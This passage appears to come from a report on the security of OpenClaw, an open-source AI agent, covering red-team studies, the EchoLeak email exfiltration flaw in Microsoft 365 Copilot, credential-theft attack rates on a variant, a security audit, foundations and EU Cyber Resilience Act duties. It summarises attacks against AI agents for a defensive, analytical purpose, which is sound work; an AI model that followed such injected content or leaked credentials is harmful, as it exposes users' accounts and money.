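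One of those decisions directly affects companies. Steinberger says OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent", so anyone who shares an agent also shares its tool access by design. In February, *Agents of Chaos* described how 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access. This is a fair complaint about headlines that presented the results as normal, but it doesn't help a company that plans to let strangers write to its agent.

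*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) ties the risk to whether several people share the agent, outsiders can reach it, it uses third-party skills, or it is connected to sensitive accounts. The shop's support agent would meet at least two of these conditions, since customers write to it and it can send money. OpenClaw's own rules would require the shop to keep the payment credentials separate from the agent that reads tickets.

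In May, OpenClaw said that after fixing a flaw, its developers write a rule to detect the same pattern in new code, and that they had 148 such rules. It also found that users who saw too many requests for permission to run commands switched approval off, so it changed how the agent asks. The new version looks inside a command that contains another command and highlights what will run.

Steinberger argues that "being open is why we got safer quickly". The record supports part of this. Outsiders found many flaws, companies such as NVIDIA and Tencent contributed staff, and the project used past reports to check new code. He also says reports have dropped significantly because the software is more secure. That may be true, but stricter rules for reports or waning interest could also reduce the number. Public attention peaked in March, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of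 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026).

Fast fixes also burdened users. heise's *Constant patching* advised them to check for updates regularly, if not daily, because security fixes came out every few days. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. A company that tests each release before installing it would struggle to keep up. The project has since added a long-lived release channel, which lets companies install fixes without taking every new feature.

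Software that builds on OpenClaw may have weaknesses of its own. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tried 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw, and 113 (55.1%) succeeded. Of the attempts to collect credentials, 85.7% worked. The researchers blame weak credential protection and a lack of control over outgoing data more than failure to keep intruders out.

### Version 2.0 and OpenClaw Enterprise

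OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. OpenClaw credits 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and says the release contains roughly half of all the code changes the project has ever accepted. The release lets several people share an agent's work and adds stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions and audit records. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw now has the security features companies asked for, "but not necessarily by default". ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), summarising a report in The Register, adds that the new sandbox is off unless someone enables it and that the program stores credentials unencrypted.

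By Anderson's reasoning, a release with this much new code should contain many flaws that are still easy to find. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). None was critical, two were high-severity, and version 2.0 includes the fixes. Some arose because a permission did not carry over correctly between steps of a request, or because a long-running agent kept its access after someone had revoked it.

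On 29 September, the project announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a separate open-source platform for companies that run many agents. It started at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have worked on it since. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) admits that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. The platform is meant to change that by separating trusted from untrusted work, keeping groups of users apart and recording what agents do. Companies host it themselves and can replace the model, the sandbox or the software that runs the agent.

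When OpenClaw Enterprise was announced, it had not reached version 1.0, and Lin recommended it for internal pilots. OpenAI and Red Hat were testing it. Lin reports that OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its code, which shows confidence but is far more access than most early users of this software should grant. Lin reports no attack test results or failure rates, so companies can't yet tell whether OpenClaw Enterprise's boundaries work.

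### Closed products had similar flaws

Closed agent products have had serious flaws too. EchoLeak let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Comparing it with OpenClaw's link flaw shows how openness can affect what happens after a flaw is found.

| | EchoLeak | OpenClaw's link flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
| Time to a fix | About four months | Days |
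| What users had to do | Nothing, because Microsoft changed its servers | Install the new version |
| Known attacks | None | None widespread |

OpenClaw produced a fix faster, but Microsoft's fix reached every customer at once. Two cases aren't enough to establish a general pattern, and EchoLeak may have been harder to fix. Microsoft's advantage in the third row comes from hosting the product, not from keeping the code secret. A company could host open-source software for its customers and update it in the same way.

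Counting flaws wouldn't settle the question either. Anyone can look up OpenClaw's published reports, but a vendor that fixes a flaw on its own servers may never mention it. OpenClaw also attracted more attention than most products, and Steinberger complains that researchers treat each flaw in it as a career trophy. It was only a few months old, and its users often gave it access to their whole computer. Any of these could explain or hide a difference in the number of flaws.

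Some open and closed products also share code. In July 2026, AISLE announced a flaw in the editors Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Google Antigravity that let an attacker run code after one click. Cursor and Antigravity are closed products based on Visual Studio Code's open-source core, which may be why one flaw affected all three. Microsoft likewise builds an agent product on OpenClaw. The controlled study Anderson wanted would have to follow an open and a closed version of the same code, with similar users and the same amount of testing. No one seems to have done this for agent software.

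### What a foundation can secure

Companies that depend on open-source software worry that its main sponsor will neglect it or change it to suit its own products. Developers often respond by giving the project to a foundation. The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects, and Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, reports that it had ten by 22 October 2026. MCP is one of them. The latest four are:

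- Open Responses, from OpenAI, a common format for calling models from different providers
- Agent Skills, from Anthropic, the format for packaging skills
- OpenEnv, from Hugging Face, which makes it easier to switch between systems for training models in sandboxes
- OpenSandbox, from Alibaba, which manages sandboxes and connects the agents inside them to other software

Neutral ownership makes it harder for one company to close a standard or shape it against competitors. If Anthropic lost interest in MCP, others could continue it under the same name. But neutral ownership doesn't guarantee that anyone will review the code or that the maintainers will choose safer defaults. MCP had already moved to the foundation when OX Security asked for a change to the development kits in January 2026, and their design didn't change. The foundation also doesn't run or inspect the thousands of MCP servers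 that others have written. A standard format for skills makes malicious skills as easy to share as legitimate ones.

OpenClaw has its own foundation, an American non-profit set up in the summer of 2026. OpenClaw says it will keep the software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. It also pays ten staff, six of them engineers, which addresses the shortage of maintainers more directly than neutral ownership does. Until the spring, Steinberger published releases alone, so one stolen password or one illness could have affected every user.

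The foundation is not fully independent of OpenAI. Steinberger works for OpenAI and still makes the main technical decisions, and the company is a major donor. The University of Michigan donates more, and more than 30 organisations work with the project, which limits OpenAI's influence somewhat. If OpenAI steered OpenClaw in an unwelcome direction, the licence would let others continue developing a copy, provided they could find enough maintainers.

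### Duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Most open-source licences disclaim all liability, so a user harmed by a flaw usually can't demand a fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. It imposes lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer.

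| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess the risks, meet the act's security requirements and document this | Adopt and document a security policy |
| After release | Handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years | Cooperate with the authorities to reduce risks |
| Flaws that attackers are exploiting | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and report finally within 14 days of a fix | Report them to the extent that the steward takes part in development |
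| Maximum fine for serious breaches | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Under the act's timetable, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. The other duties in the table, including those in the article on stewards, take effect on 11 December 2027. Individual volunteers who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the act.

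The Agentic AI Foundation and the OpenClaw Foundation look like stewards, but whether the act covers a given project depends on how people supply it in the EU. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would be a manufacturer. It would have to check the open-source parts it uses and report any flaw it finds to their maintainers, along with its fix if it has written one. This could bring paid work back to the projects that companies depend on. It could also bring maintainers more reports, which the act doesn't require manufacturers to help with.

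If the shop bought such a product, its supplier would be legally required to provide security updates. If it instead downloaded OpenClaw Enterprise and ran it for its own staff, it would not become a manufacturer. However, with no manufacturer to rely on, it would have to follow the project's security notices, turn on the sandbox and install each fix itself.
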